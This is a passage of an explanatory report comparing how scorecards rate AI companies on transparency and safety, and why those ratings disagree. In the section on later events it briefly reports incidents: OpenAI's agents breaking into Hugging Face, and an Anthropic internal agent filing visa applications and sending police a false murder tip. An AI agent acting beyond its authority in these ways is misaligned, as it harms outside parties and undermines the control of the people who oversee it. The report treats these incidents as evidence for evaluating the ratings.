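The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much AI companies disclose about their models, not how safe the models are. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as Gemini or Llama, that developers can build into many products. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton have published three editions since October 2023. In the latest, from December 2025, Google scored 41 out of 100, Amazon 39 and Meta 31. Microsoft appeared only in the May 2024 edition, where it scored 62.

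Two of the index's leaders, Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman, also worked on the White House study. Like that study, the index gives companies points for what they disclose, but most of it covers subjects such as training data, energy use and the number of users. Only about a quarter of the 2025 questions concern risks, safeguards or rules for using a model.

### How a company earns a point

Each edition has 100 indicators, yes-or-no questions worth one point each. They cover the resources that went into a model, the model itself and its use after release. One example is whether the company has disclosed how it protects the model's weights from theft. The researchers specify what an adequate answer must contain, and in 2025 they also gave companies an example answer.

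As in the White House study, two researchers score every answer independently. They then send the company its scores, which it can contest by clarifying an answer or disclosing more. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), this stage raised the average score by almost 10 points in 2025. Google and Amazon finished only two points apart, so whether a company replies to the researchers can affect its rank more than a real difference in openness.

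The two scorers initially agreed on 89.4 percent of the 2025 decisions. That is roughly three quarters of the way from the agreement expected by chance to perfect agreement, compared with about half in the White House study.

The researchers have changed how they collect evidence with each edition:

- **October 2023:** For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index (2023)*, they searched for public documents themselves and gave companies two weeks to contest the scores.
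- **May 2024:** Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, asked companies to report on all 100 indicators. Companies could include unpublished information, which then became public, and they chose which of their models to submit.
- **December 2025:** Google, Meta, Amazon and four other companies wrote their own reports. The researchers wrote reports for six companies that did not, including Anthropic, with help from an AI agent that searched for documents.

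Microsoft declined to take part in 2025, and the researchers did not write a report for it. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

### The four companies' scores

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
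| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Microsoft | Not rated | 62 | Declined |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Average of all companies | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Number of companies | 10 | 14 | 13 |

Microsoft's score of 62 is calculated from the other companies' scores and the average and spread that Bommasani and colleagues reported. It is the highest score any of the four companies has received, but it applies to Phi-2, a small model whose weights anyone could download, and not to the OpenAI models that Microsoft relies on.

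Seven of Microsoft's points came from questions about the people who produce or label training data, such as what they earn and where they live. Microsoft got all seven by disclosing that it had used no outside workers to do this for Phi-2. That disclosure is useful, but it took much less effort than describing a large workforce would have.

Google and Amazon received the same mark on 82 of the 100 indicators in 2025. Of the other 18, Google earned the point on ten and Amazon on eight, so which company ranks higher depends on the researchers' choice of indicators.

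The researchers have ties to some of the companies they score. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, two months before the index came out. Wan and colleagues say that the scores were final by then and that Bommasani reviewed Klyman's work. The Stanford center that runs the index also has partnerships with Google and with IBM, which got the highest score, 95. The researchers publish each company's report, so readers can check the disclosures behind a score.

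### Scores for risks and safeguards

The 2025 results include separate scores for groups of indicators. Five groups, with 27 indicators between them, are the most relevant to safety:

| Group of indicators | Points available | Google | Meta | Amazon | Average of 13 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks and how the company tests for them | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Safeguards for the model itself | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1.8 |
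| Monitoring after release | 7 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Safeguards in products and for customers | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3.8 |
| Rules for acceptable use | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3.5 |
| **Total** | **27** | **15** | **9** | **18** | **13.7** |

Amazon leads Google by three points on these indicators, although it trails by two overall. Meta scored half as many points as Amazon on them but one more on the other 73. Part of Meta's total is unrelated to severe risks. For example, Meta was the only one of the three to disclose anything about the environmental impact of training its model.

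All three companies listed the risks they had considered while developing their models. None got the point for testing a model's risks before release and publishing the results when the model came out. A company that tests thoroughly but publishes its results later does not get the point.

Amazon earned its extra point for risks by naming the outside parties it had hired to evaluate them. It had missed a similar point in the White House study, but the index scored a later model, Nova Premier.

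Safeguards for the model itself include extra training to refuse harmful requests. Google and Amazon listed such safeguards and described how they protect their weights from theft. Amazon also explained which safeguard addressed which risk. Meta got no points in this group.

### Why the average rose in 2024

The average score rose by 21 points between the first two editions, which used the same indicators. Changes in the list of companies account for little of the rise, since the eight companies in both editions gained 19 points on average.

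Most of the increase came from new disclosures. Bommasani and colleagues found that companies had released previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score. The rest may have come from documents the researchers missed in 2023, or from better documentation of newer models.

Much of the information first appeared in reports that companies wrote for the index, which is fairly direct evidence that the index led them to disclose more. Some disclosures were minor, however. OpenAI's only change was to explain that it had withdrawn an unreliable tool for detecting AI-written text.

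Amazon gained the most of the three companies that appeared in both editions, and some of its gains concerned safety. It earned three more of the seven points then available for risks, while Google and Meta each earned one more. Amazon also gained three of the five points for its usage policy, while Google gained two and Meta none. None of the three gained points for describing safeguards for the model itself, so their higher totals are not evidence that they had become more open about those safeguards.

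The index may also have prompted disclosures about security. The White House study found that, by the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they protected model weights. A year later, Wan and colleagues found that eight of 13 had disclosed such measures, and they credit the index for some of this change. The two studies covered different companies and used different questions, so the figures alone don't prove that the index led to more disclosure.

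### Why the average fell in 2025

The average then fell by 17 points, mostly because the list of companies changed. Wan and colleagues describe the fall as a reversal of the earlier progress, but the nine companies in both editions dropped by about six points, from an average of 55 to 49. Five companies that had averaged 63 in 2024 left the index, and the four that joined averaged 22.

Even the six-point drop is an unreliable measure of how disclosure changed, because the researchers rewrote most of the index. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were revised and nine were unchanged. Many of the revised indicators were stricter. For example, companies could previously get a point for describing a model's capabilities in broad terms such as "text generation", but in 2025 they had to list the capabilities they had specifically trained the model to improve.

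Anthropic and Mistral also stopped writing their own reports. This may have lowered their scores, because researchers can't include information that a company has never published. On average, the reports that the researchers wrote scored about half as high as those that companies wrote.

Comparing a company's answers to the same question in both years gives better evidence. By 2024, Meta had published a list of the kinds of behavior it had tried to prevent in Llama 2, such as helping with crimes or giving unqualified medical advice. It published no similar list for Llama 4, and no technical report on the model. It also stopped stating how many chips it had used for training, and gave only their type and the total hours they ran.

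Meta's total fell by 29 points, with large losses in all three parts of the index. Stricter questions probably account for some of the drop, but Meta clearly disclosed less about Llama 4 than about Llama 2.

The evidence against Amazon and Google is much weaker. Amazon's total fell by only two points and Google's by six, and tougher questions could explain both drops. Amazon also told the researchers that it did not publish a versioning protocol for Nova, although it had promised to notify customers about new versions of its older Titan models and give them time to switch.

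Google defended withholding some information, arguing that publishing the computing power used for training, together with other technical details, could reveal trade secrets and make its models easier to reverse-engineer. This is a reasonable argument for keeping some technical details private, but it doesn't apply equally to every indicator. Wan and colleagues note that Google did describe its protections against theft, and they think companies can do so with little or no loss of security.

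### The objection from open-model developers

Soon after the first edition appeared, Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) argued in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* that the index really measured how well a company documents a commercial product. They published the critique on the blog of EleutherAI, a research group that releases its models openly.

The critics' main example was BLOOMZ, an open model built by a large research collaboration. The index gave it 53 points, but the critics counted 85. They said the index's researchers had overlooked information in a paper linked from the model's documentation. They also found more than ten questions that made little sense for a model released for research, such as how many people it had affected, which the developers of an open model often can't know. The critics disclosed that they had a stake in the result,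 since all of them had worked on the project or belonged to institutions that took part in it.

GPT-4 scored 48 even though OpenAI had revealed almost nothing about how it built the model. Critics complained that releasing a model's weights and training data, which they considered the most important forms of openness, earned only three points in total.

The index's creators replied that a developer that releases weights can score on six indicators, including those for a change log and a policy on retiring old versions. Critics at EleutherAI found that GPT-4, whose weights are secret, had earned five of those six points. The index's creators also said they would give points to any developer that said it did not store or sell user data. The critics thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny practices that obviously did not apply to them.

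The critics were right that five of the six points did not depend on releasing weights. Still, the three developers whose main models were open all finished in the top four, and Meta came first. If the index was biased against open models, correcting the bias would probably have increased Meta's lead over Google and Amazon.

Later editions dealt with some of these complaints. Letting companies write their own reports made the researchers less likely to miss a document. People did miss information, and the AI agent used in 2025 found what they had overlooked on an average of 13 indicators per company. The critics had also noted that developers who rent computers may not know how much energy they use. In 2025, such a developer could earn the point by saying so and naming the company that had the information. Nathan Lambert, the critique's first author, was one of the outside reviewers of the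 new indicators.

Releasing a model's weights does not guarantee a good score. Meta released Llama 4's weights but scored lower than Google and Amazon, which submitted closed models. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* singles out Meta and DeepSeek as major open developers that disclose little. People who download a model can study how it behaves, but they can't easily find out what data it was trained on or which tests its developer ran.

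### How a company can score well with weak safeguards

A company can earn a point by publishing bad results. Suppose one company reports that attackers got past its safeguards in 40 percent of attempts, while another measured a rate of 1 percent but kept it private. Only the first company gets the point for disclosing how well its safeguards work.

Bommasani and colleagues warn that "transparency does not equate to responsibility". In 2024, a company could earn points by disclosing that it had no safeguards. The researchers explained that developers of open models often missed points in this area because they had not explicitly said that they applied none.

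The critics made a similar point about the indicators on risk. They compared AI developers to a gun company that hands out pamphlets about firearm injuries, which may be good practice but does not make the company more transparent. The comparison is a little unfair, because when a developer lists the risks it considered, outsiders can test the model for those risks or point out any the developer left off.

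Meta scored zero for safeguards in the model itself, but Llama 4 may still have had some. Google and Amazon described their safeguards but did not publish adequate evidence of how well they worked. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published such evidence in 2025, so the index can't show whether the safeguards at Google, Meta or Amazon were strong or weak.

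## Why the ratings disagree about the same company

Microsoft's latest score is 3 percent on one scorecard and 75 percent on another. Meta is slightly ahead of Google DeepMind in SaferAI's study but far behind it on AI Lab Watch (2025). The table gives the most recent result from each of the six scorecards, two of which rate Google instead of Google DeepMind.

| Scorecard | Published | Google DeepMind | Meta | Microsoft | Amazon |
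|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverhulme Centre's policy ranking | October 2023 | 75% | 48% | 75% | 58% |
| White House commitments scorecard | 2025 | 77%, as Google | 67% | 73% | 67% |
| AI Lab Watch | July 2025 | 21% | 5% | 3% | Not rated |
| SaferAI's framework scores | December 2025 | 20% | 21% | 18% | 18% |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | December 2025 | 41 out of 100, as Google | 31 | Declined (62 in May 2024) | 39 |
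| AI Safety Index | July 2026 | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | Not rated | Not rated |

In April 2026, the University of California, Berkeley, also assessed Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI against a list of high-priority practices for managing the risks of general-purpose AI. eWeek reported, without giving scores, that the companies followed these practices to varying degrees and that the assessment recommended better documentation and controls, including after a model's release.

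The ratings in the table disagree partly because they cover different periods. The first row is based on policies from 2023 and the last on evidence gathered up to June 2026. But scorecards published in the same month have also disagreed.

### Scope, measurement and weight

Investors face similar disagreement among agencies that rate companies' environmental, social and governance practices. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six of these ratings for the same 924 companies. The correlation between pairs of ratings averaged 0.54 and was as low as 0.38, where 1 means that two ratings rise and fall together exactly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

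Credit ratings from different agencies, by contrast, have a correlation of 0.99. Berg and colleagues say this is partly because a credit rating predicts one clearly defined event, a default, while people disagree about what good conduct is. There is also no agreed definition of safety for an AI company.

The researchers traced the disagreement to three sources:

- **Scope:** One rater considers something that another ignores, such as lobbying.
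- **Measurement:** Two raters judge the same thing by different evidence. One might assess how a company treats its workers by how many leave, and another by how many labor cases end up in court.
- **Weight:** Raters disagree about how much each subject should count.

To separate the effects of scope, measurement and weight, the researchers sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated the weight each rater gave to each category. Categories that only one of two raters used showed the effect of scope. For categories both used, the researchers applied identical weights, so any remaining difference came from measurement. Differences in weight accounted for the rest of the disagreement.

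Measurement caused 56 percent of the disagreement, scope (what the raters covered) 38 percent, and weight (how much each item counted) only 6 percent.

How much of the disagreement is attributed to scope or measurement depends on how broad the categories are. If Berg and colleagues had matched only identical indicators, they would have attributed all of the disagreement to scope, because the raters had none in common. With a second statistical method, scope mattered as much as measurement, but weight still mattered little.

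The study also found that a company that scored well with a rater in one category tended to score well with the same rater in others. This "rater effect" explained about 15 percent of the variation in category scores. It may occur because a single analyst rates a company in every category, so a good general impression raises every mark. Among the AI scorecards, AI Lab Watch is the most exposed to this problem because one person gave all the marks.

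### Why Meta leads Google DeepMind on only one scorecard

The AI scorecards have too few companies in common for the full statistical analysis. But SaferAI and AI Lab Watch publish their weights, so readers can do a rough version by hand.

AI Lab Watch put Google DeepMind 16.4 points ahead of Meta, while the dimension scores from Stelling and colleagues put it 0.8 points behind, a difference of about 17 points. The next table shows how much each subject contributed to Google DeepMind's lead. Each figure is Google DeepMind's mark minus Meta's, multiplied by the subject's weight, so a negative figure means Meta was ahead.

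| Subject | AI Lab Watch | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying and assessing risks | 7.6 | −1.8 |
| Safeguards, including security | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Safety research and planning | 5.5 | Not scored |
| Sharing information on risks | 1.0 | Not a separate subject |
| Governance | Not scored | −0.8 |
| **Total** | **16.4** | **−0.8** |

Differences in scope account for about 7 of the 17 points. These points come from the last three subjects, which only one of the scorecards treats separately. More than half of the 7 come from published safety research, which raises Google DeepMind's score from AI Lab Watch but not from SaferAI.

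The other 10 points come from the two subjects that both scorecards cover, and differences in weight explain little of that lead. If SaferAI had used AI Lab Watch's weights for these subjects, Google DeepMind would have led by about 2 points on them, compared with 10 in AI Lab Watch. If AI Lab Watch had used SaferAI's weights, Google DeepMind's lead there would have risen to about 15 points, increasing the disagreement.

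Most of the difference on the shared subjects is therefore due to measurement, especially of how companies assess risk. Stein-Perlman asked whether a company had tested its models for dangerous capabilities and gave Meta 1 percent. SaferAI asked whether the company's framework explained how it would identify and measure risks, and Meta had written detailed scenarios of possible disasters. Both ratings could be right, because a company can write a good plan and carry out little of it.

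Stelling and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They say Meta made more explicit commitments on risk modeling and monitoring, while Google DeepMind often left itself discretion, with phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". In their view, the scorecards complement each other because they measure different parts of safety practice. If a reader treats written plans and completed tests as separate subjects, differences in scope could explain nearly all of the disagreement, but adjusting the weights would still not resolve it.

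Timing does not explain the disagreement. SaferAI's previous edition came out in July 2025, the same month as these AI Lab Watch scores, and it also had Meta ahead, by 22 percent to 20. Stein-Perlman later raised Meta's score for risk assessment to 6 percent, but that change alone would have narrowed the gap by only 1.4 points.

SaferAI's own marks for Meta changed more on individual dimensions than in total. In July, two Future of Life Institute grading sheets that use SaferAI's criteria, *Risk Identification* (2025) and *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), gave Meta 33 and 36 percent. In December, SaferAI gave it 23 and 27 percent on the same dimensions, although Meta didn't replace its framework until April 2026. Meta's total fell by only one point, so its marks for risk treatment must have risen enough to offset most of the loss.

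SaferAI changed its marks for what was probably the same text by nine or ten points on two dimensions, far more than Meta's overall lead. One possible reason is that when a company changed its framework, SaferAI also reviewed the other companies' marks for consistency.

### Microsoft's 3, 18 and 73 percent

Wang and colleagues gave Microsoft 73 percent for keeping its promises to the White House. SaferAI gave it 18 percent and AI Lab Watch 3 percent. Much of the difference arises because some scorecards are harder to score well on than others.

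| Scorecard | Microsoft | Average of all companies rated | Microsoft's rank among the five companies on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments scorecard | 73% | 53% | 4th |
| SaferAI's framework scores | 18% | 19% | 5th |
| AI Lab Watch | 3% | 11% | 5th |

Berg and colleagues dealt with this problem by converting every rating to a scale with the same average and spread. On such a scale, Microsoft would still be well above average in the White House study, about average in SaferAI's and well below average on AI Lab Watch.

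But those averages cover different groups of companies. The White House study included Adobe, Salesforce and Apple, which pulled its average down. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft appear on all three scorecards, and Microsoft came last or second to last among them every time. Its standing among the largest developers is therefore fairly consistent across the scorecards.

Different weights could not make Microsoft's two percentages equal. Its best category on AI Lab Watch was safety research, at 15 percent, so its total there could not exceed 15 percent. Its lowest score on any of the eight White House promises was one point out of three, so its total for those could not fall below 33 percent.

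Scope explains a little of the difference. Microsoft earned four of its 22 White House points for marking AI-generated sound and images, which AI Lab Watch does not cover. Without those four indicators, its White House score would still be 69 percent.

The scorecards' standards on the same subject differ much more. Wang and colleagues gave Microsoft two of three points for protecting its model weights, partly because it had described a secure environment for research. AI Lab Watch, whose standard is much higher, gave it zero for security. A company with good ordinary security could meet the first standard but not the second.

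The two ratings also set different standards for sharing information. Microsoft earned three of the four White House points on this subject, and could have earned all three just by joining groups. Joining one such group, a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, earned every company in the study a point. Stein-Perlman wanted companies to tell others about actual incidents, risks and capabilities, and gave Microsoft no credit.

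### How closely two scorecards agree on rankings

The ratings use different scales, so the table compares ranks instead of scores. Five companies appear in both SaferAI's December 2025 study and the last two editions of the AI Safety Index, and the table ranks them only against each other. The 2026 ranks come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

| Company | SaferAI, December 2025 | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
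|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Meta | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| xAI | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation turns such a comparison into a single number, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For *n* companies, if *d* is the difference between a company's two ranks, the formula is:

1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

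With five companies, the fraction's denominator is 120. In the December 2025 edition, Meta was two places lower than in SaferAI's ranking, and Google DeepMind and xAI were each one place higher. The squared differences add up to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. In July 2026, only Meta and Google DeepMind had different ranks, by one place each, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

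These figures suggest strong agreement, but with only five companies, the evidence is weak. A random ordering of the five would match SaferAI's ranking at least as well as the 2026 edition does about once in 24 tries, and at least as well as the 2025 edition does about once in nine.

Small differences in score can also change the correlations considerably. If Google DeepMind had scored one more point in SaferAI's study, it would have ranked above Meta, and the correlations would have been 0.9 and 1.

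Most of the agreement comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which take the first two places in every column. Among Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI alone, the correlation is −0.5 with the 2025 edition and 0.5 with the 2026 edition. The high overall correlations are therefore almost no evidence that the two scorecards agree on Google DeepMind and Meta.

In *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review*, the Future of Life Institute says that the July 2025 edition of its ratings included SaferAI's grades for safety frameworks. In 2026 the institute used SaferAI's criteria for one of its six domains, so the two raters may miss the same problems.

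The five companies would stay in the same order without the shared domain, so that domain alone does not produce the 0.9. In that domain, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, which reversed SaferAI's order. Both companies had revised their frameworks by then, so the reviewers did not necessarily disagree with SaferAI about the same text.

### How to test whether graders agree

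The AI Safety Index keeps its reviewers' grades confidential, and SaferAI publishes only the marks its team settled on, so it would take a new study to find out how much a company's result depends on who grades it.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria, each graded from A to F, with 21 indicators to guide the graders and three ways to do the grading. The criteria cover whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders could check. SaferAI mostly assesses whether a commitment is present, while graders using this rubric also judge whether there is good reason to think it would work. The paper illustrates the rubric with invented frameworks and does not grade any company.

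The simplest method is a survey. Alaga and colleagues suggest sending each framework to independent experts, preferably more than 20, and publishing both the average grade and the spread. If 18 of 20 experts preferred Google DeepMind's framework to Meta's, another panel would probably rank the two the same way, but if the experts split evenly, the order would depend on who was on the panel.

The spread of grades could also be used to calculate a reliability score, as Berg and colleagues did for their six raters. Those raters scored only 0.55 on Krippendorff's alpha. Researchers usually want at least 0.8 on this measure and treat 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

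A Delphi study adds a discussion to the survey. After the first round, the experts see the combined grades and anonymous summaries of the reasons for them, discuss them in a workshop, and can then change their grades. If a disagreement disappears when someone points out an overlooked passage, it was probably a mistake about the evidence. If it persists, the experts may have different standards. Alaga and colleagues warn that participants may follow the leading experts instead of the best arguments, so the first-round grades are the better test of reliability.

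The third method is an audit, in which experts see confidential documents and interview staff. Comparing their grades with grades based only on public documents would show how much outsiders miss. An audit costs more than a survey, and the company has to cooperate.

An experiment could separate the effect of the graders from the effect of the criteria. Two groups could each grade Meta and Google DeepMind once with SaferAI's criteria and once with AI Lab Watch's. If both groups rated Meta higher on SaferAI's criteria and Google DeepMind higher on AI Lab Watch's, the criteria would explain the disagreement. If the groups reached conflicting results with the same criteria, differences between graders would explain part of it.

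The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence published the scoring spreadsheet for the 2023 policy ranking, so anyone can already enter different scores and see how the totals change.

Few people have the expertise to use the rubric, and graders may struggle to tell neighboring grades apart. The rubric also doesn't weight its seven criteria, and Alaga and colleagues advise against combining the grades into one. They argue that a framework with an F for credibility and robustness would not deserve praise even if it got an A for everything else.

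For those who want a single number anyway, they suggest multiplying the scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance, so that one very low score greatly lowers the result. All six scorecards add or average scores instead, so a company can offset a serious weakness with strengths elsewhere.

### Which findings survive a change of scorecard

The ratings of each of the four companies are inconsistent across scorecards. Google DeepMind, for example, earned about three quarters of the points on two scorecards and about a fifth on two others. Comparisons between companies are more consistent. Anthropic scored higher than all four on every scorecard except possibly the transparency index, which measures something broader than safety.

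Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta on five of the six scorecards. The exception is SaferAI's study, which puts them less than a point apart. The six are not fully independent, because some share researchers or material. Google's lead on the transparency index is also recent, since Meta scored higher in the first two editions.

Meta repeatedly scored poorly for showing how it protects its model weights. It was weak on this in the 2023 ranking and got no points for it in the White House study or from AI Lab Watch. SaferAI gave it 10 percent for describing its security measures.

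**Microsoft** placed above Meta in the 2023 ranking and the White House study, but below it in SaferAI's study and on AI Lab Watch. Its weakness in assessing severe risks is more consistent. SaferAI gave it 7 percent for identifying risks, AI Lab Watch gave it 1 percent for assessing them, and the White House study found no results on chemical, biological or nuclear dangers in Microsoft's report on Phi-4. All these findings predate the framework Microsoft published in February 2026.

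**Amazon** trails Google DeepMind or Google on all four scorecards that rate it, but by only two points on each of the two most recent. Whether it ranks above or below Meta varies by scorecard. Amazon usually scores well for describing its security. It received the highest mark in SaferAI's study and credit in both the 2023 ranking and the transparency index. But it received only one of three points for protecting model weights in the White House study.

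## Whether scores reflect conduct or change it

Several scorecards can agree about a company and still be wrong about how it behaves, because most of them rely on what companies publish. A better check is criterion validity, which is how well the scores match what the companies later did. So far, only a few episodes allow that comparison.

### Scores beside later events

In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card. The company had committed to sharing its test results, and outsiders could easily see that the card was missing. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, described such cards as standard in the industry.

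SaferAI had given xAI its lowest rating nine months earlier, which fits what happened. The AI Safety Index fits less well, because the Future of Life Institute scored xAI above Meta, 1.23 to 1.06, on July 17, the day Nolan's article appeared. But both scores were a D, and one missing document shouldn't have much effect on an average of six domains.

xAI did publish a card for a later model, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. In July 2026 it still got only a D- for Risk Assessment, and one reviewer saw "gaping holes" in its testing. The reviewers were evidently looking for more than the existence of a card.

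Google's lapse was milder. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. Critics called the card late and thin. The White House study had given Google six of seven points for public reporting, using evidence that ended three months before the release. That score did not predict the delay, but it was based on the much older Gemini 1.0. A scorer who checks for documents on a single date can also miss that one was published late.

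OpenAI led the Risk Assessment domain in July 2026, the same month its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The break-in is weaker evidence against the index than it appears, because OpenAI's leading grade was a C+, the same letter grade as Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's, and it measured how the company tests its models, not how well it contains them.

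Before the break-in, the index's written comments described a relevant weakness that its letter grade did not reveal. OpenAI had disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", and the Future of Life Institute concluded that the risks of using a model inside the company during that period had gone largely unassessed.

Meta's best-known failures concern children. One of the index's reviewers cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety and incidents involving sexual companion chatbots. Meta got a D- for Current Harms, but the reviewers already knew about these events, so the grade can't count as a prediction of them. The White House study is a fairer test because it came earlier. It gave Meta the point for protecting children, but that point did not depend on how safe children were on Meta's products.

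Microsoft and Amazon are harder to check, because the Future of Life Institute compiles incidents only for the companies it grades. All four companies can be compared on one promise, the Seoul commitment to publish a safety framework by February 2025. They all met the deadline, so this comparison cannot show whether the higher-scoring companies are more reliable.

### Why a handful of incidents settles so little

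Serious incidents are rare enough for luck to hide large differences between companies. Suppose a careful company averages one serious incident a year and a careless company two, and that the incidents are independent. In any single year, the careless company has about a 39 percent chance of having no more incidents than the careful one. Over ten years that chance falls to about 4 percent, but by then both companies would have replaced their models and policies many times.

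Companies also differ in how many people use their products. If one company has 200 million users and five incidents, and another has 20 million users and one incident, the first has more incidents but half as many per user. Usage figures would help correct for this, but companies often keep them private.

Incident counts also depend on how hard a company looks for incidents. In October 2026 Anthropic revealed that one of its internal agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent the police a false tip about an unsolved murder. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the governments involved months after the events, apparently because it had only just found them in its logs. The White House then ordered frontier developers to disclose any similar incidents they knew about. A company that had never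 searched its logs would have had nothing to report, so its record would have looked cleaner than Anthropic's.

METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log their agents' misbehavior systematically and investigate the most serious cases in depth, ideally with independent researchers. Consistent logs would make incident counts much more useful for testing the ratings.

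The outcome also has to concern the same thing the score measures. Grok 4's missing card was a failure of openness, the Hugging Face break-in was a failure to control agents, and the finding against Meta was about children. None of them tests, for example, SaferAI's marks for a company's plans to prevent biological weapons. A company whose plans work looks the same from outside as one that has no plans and is lucky, because nothing visible happens at either.

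### What a proper test looks like

*How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2007) compared the environmental ratings of 588 American companies with their toxic emissions and their penalties for breaking environmental rules. KLD, a firm that advises socially conscious investors, rated the companies between 1991 and 2003.

KLD recorded seven kinds of environmental strength, such as recycling, and seven kinds of concern, such as hazardous waste. The concerns summarized a company's past record fairly well, and companies with more concerns later polluted slightly more and broke more rules. The strengths did not accurately predict either.

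Chatterji and colleagues also asked whether KLD's ratings added anything to what was already public. Pollution usually changes little from year to year, so anyone can make a reasonable forecast from last year's figures. A rating that also considers how well a company is managed should be more accurate than that forecast. They found evidence that KLD was not making the best use of the available data.

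This is a reason for caution about AI scorecards, which give most of their points for things that resemble KLD's strengths, such as commitments, policies and published plans. If the same pattern holds, the promises a company has broken would be a better guide to its conduct than the promises it has made. Pollution and AI are very different, though, so the pattern may not carry over.

Nobody can run the same test on AI companies yet. Chatterji and colleagues had 3,831 yearly observations and emissions data that companies reported to the government. SaferAI found only twelve companies with a safety framework, and no regulator publishes a comparable annual measure of harm from their models.

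Researchers could run a smaller test now by recording, for every major model, whether the developer published a model card with safety results on the day of release. Each company releases several models a year, anyone can check the dates, and the same question applies to large and small companies. Researchers could then compare these records with scores from before the releases to see whether highly rated companies publish on time more often. The test would cover only openness, but it would count every major release instead of relying on a few well-known embarrassments.

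### How a rating is supposed to change a company

Raters hope to influence the companies as well as describe them. Stelling and colleagues expect a company to care about its score mainly where its reputation affects hiring and relations with regulators. Investors could use the scores to judge their exposure to AI risks, and businesses that build on a company's models could use them to see what risks they might inherit. A company can also learn from detailed criticism what to fix. Once one developer has made a commitment, its rivals have a harder time arguing that the commitment is impractical.

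Safety scores can change a company's conduct only if someone with influence over it pays attention to them. A researcher choosing between job offers might well care about a D+. Someone buying shares in Amazon or Microsoft has to consider retail sales, office software and cloud computing, and may never look at a safety score.

Tegmark, of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its index was already influencing "internal discussions" at the companies. He noted that more than half of them had completed the latest survey, after showing almost no interest at first. Completing the survey is weak evidence of influence on safety, because it takes little effort. xAI also failed to return it in 2026, for the first time since the index began.

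### What happened when raters graded other industries

Researchers have had time to study how companies responded to KLD's ratings. In *How firms respond to being rated* (2010), Chatterji and Toffel examined several hundred companies. They expected poor ratings to have the most effect, especially on companies that could improve cheaply or had more to gain from improving.

Chatterji and Toffel found that companies rated poorly by KLD went on to improve their environmental performance more than other companies did. The improvement was concentrated in highly regulated industries and in companies with cheap ways to cut pollution. The study used an expansion of KLD's coverage, which added companies that had done nothing to prompt a rating. A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading, because a company that attracts a rater's attention may already be changing.

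Sharkey and Bromley found that the ratings could affect companies that KLD had not rated. As KLD rated more of a company's peers, the company tended to cut its toxic emissions, perhaps because its managers expected to be rated next. This happened only in highly regulated industries. If AI companies react the same way, the AI Safety Index could put some pressure on Microsoft and Amazon without grading them, and that pressure should increase with regulation.

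A good rating can lead a company to do less of what earned it. KLD classed companies as generous if they gave at least 1.5 percent of their pretax profits to charity, and hoped the others would give more. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) reports that the companies classed as generous cut their giving by about a quarter, from just over 2 percent of profits to about 1.5 percent. The companies that had fallen short did not give more.

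Lewis and Carlos suspect that managers didn't want shareholders to think they were giving away too much money. An AI company whose investors see safety work as a delay might react the same way if it were named the safest. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are less likely to do so for now, because none of them has a safety score high enough to worry shareholders.

These studies suggest that the four companies, because their scores are poor, will respond first where problems are easy to fix and regulators are watching. Governance fits that description best. A company can name a responsible executive or give its internal auditors a role in AI safety without new scientific research.

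### What the four companies changed

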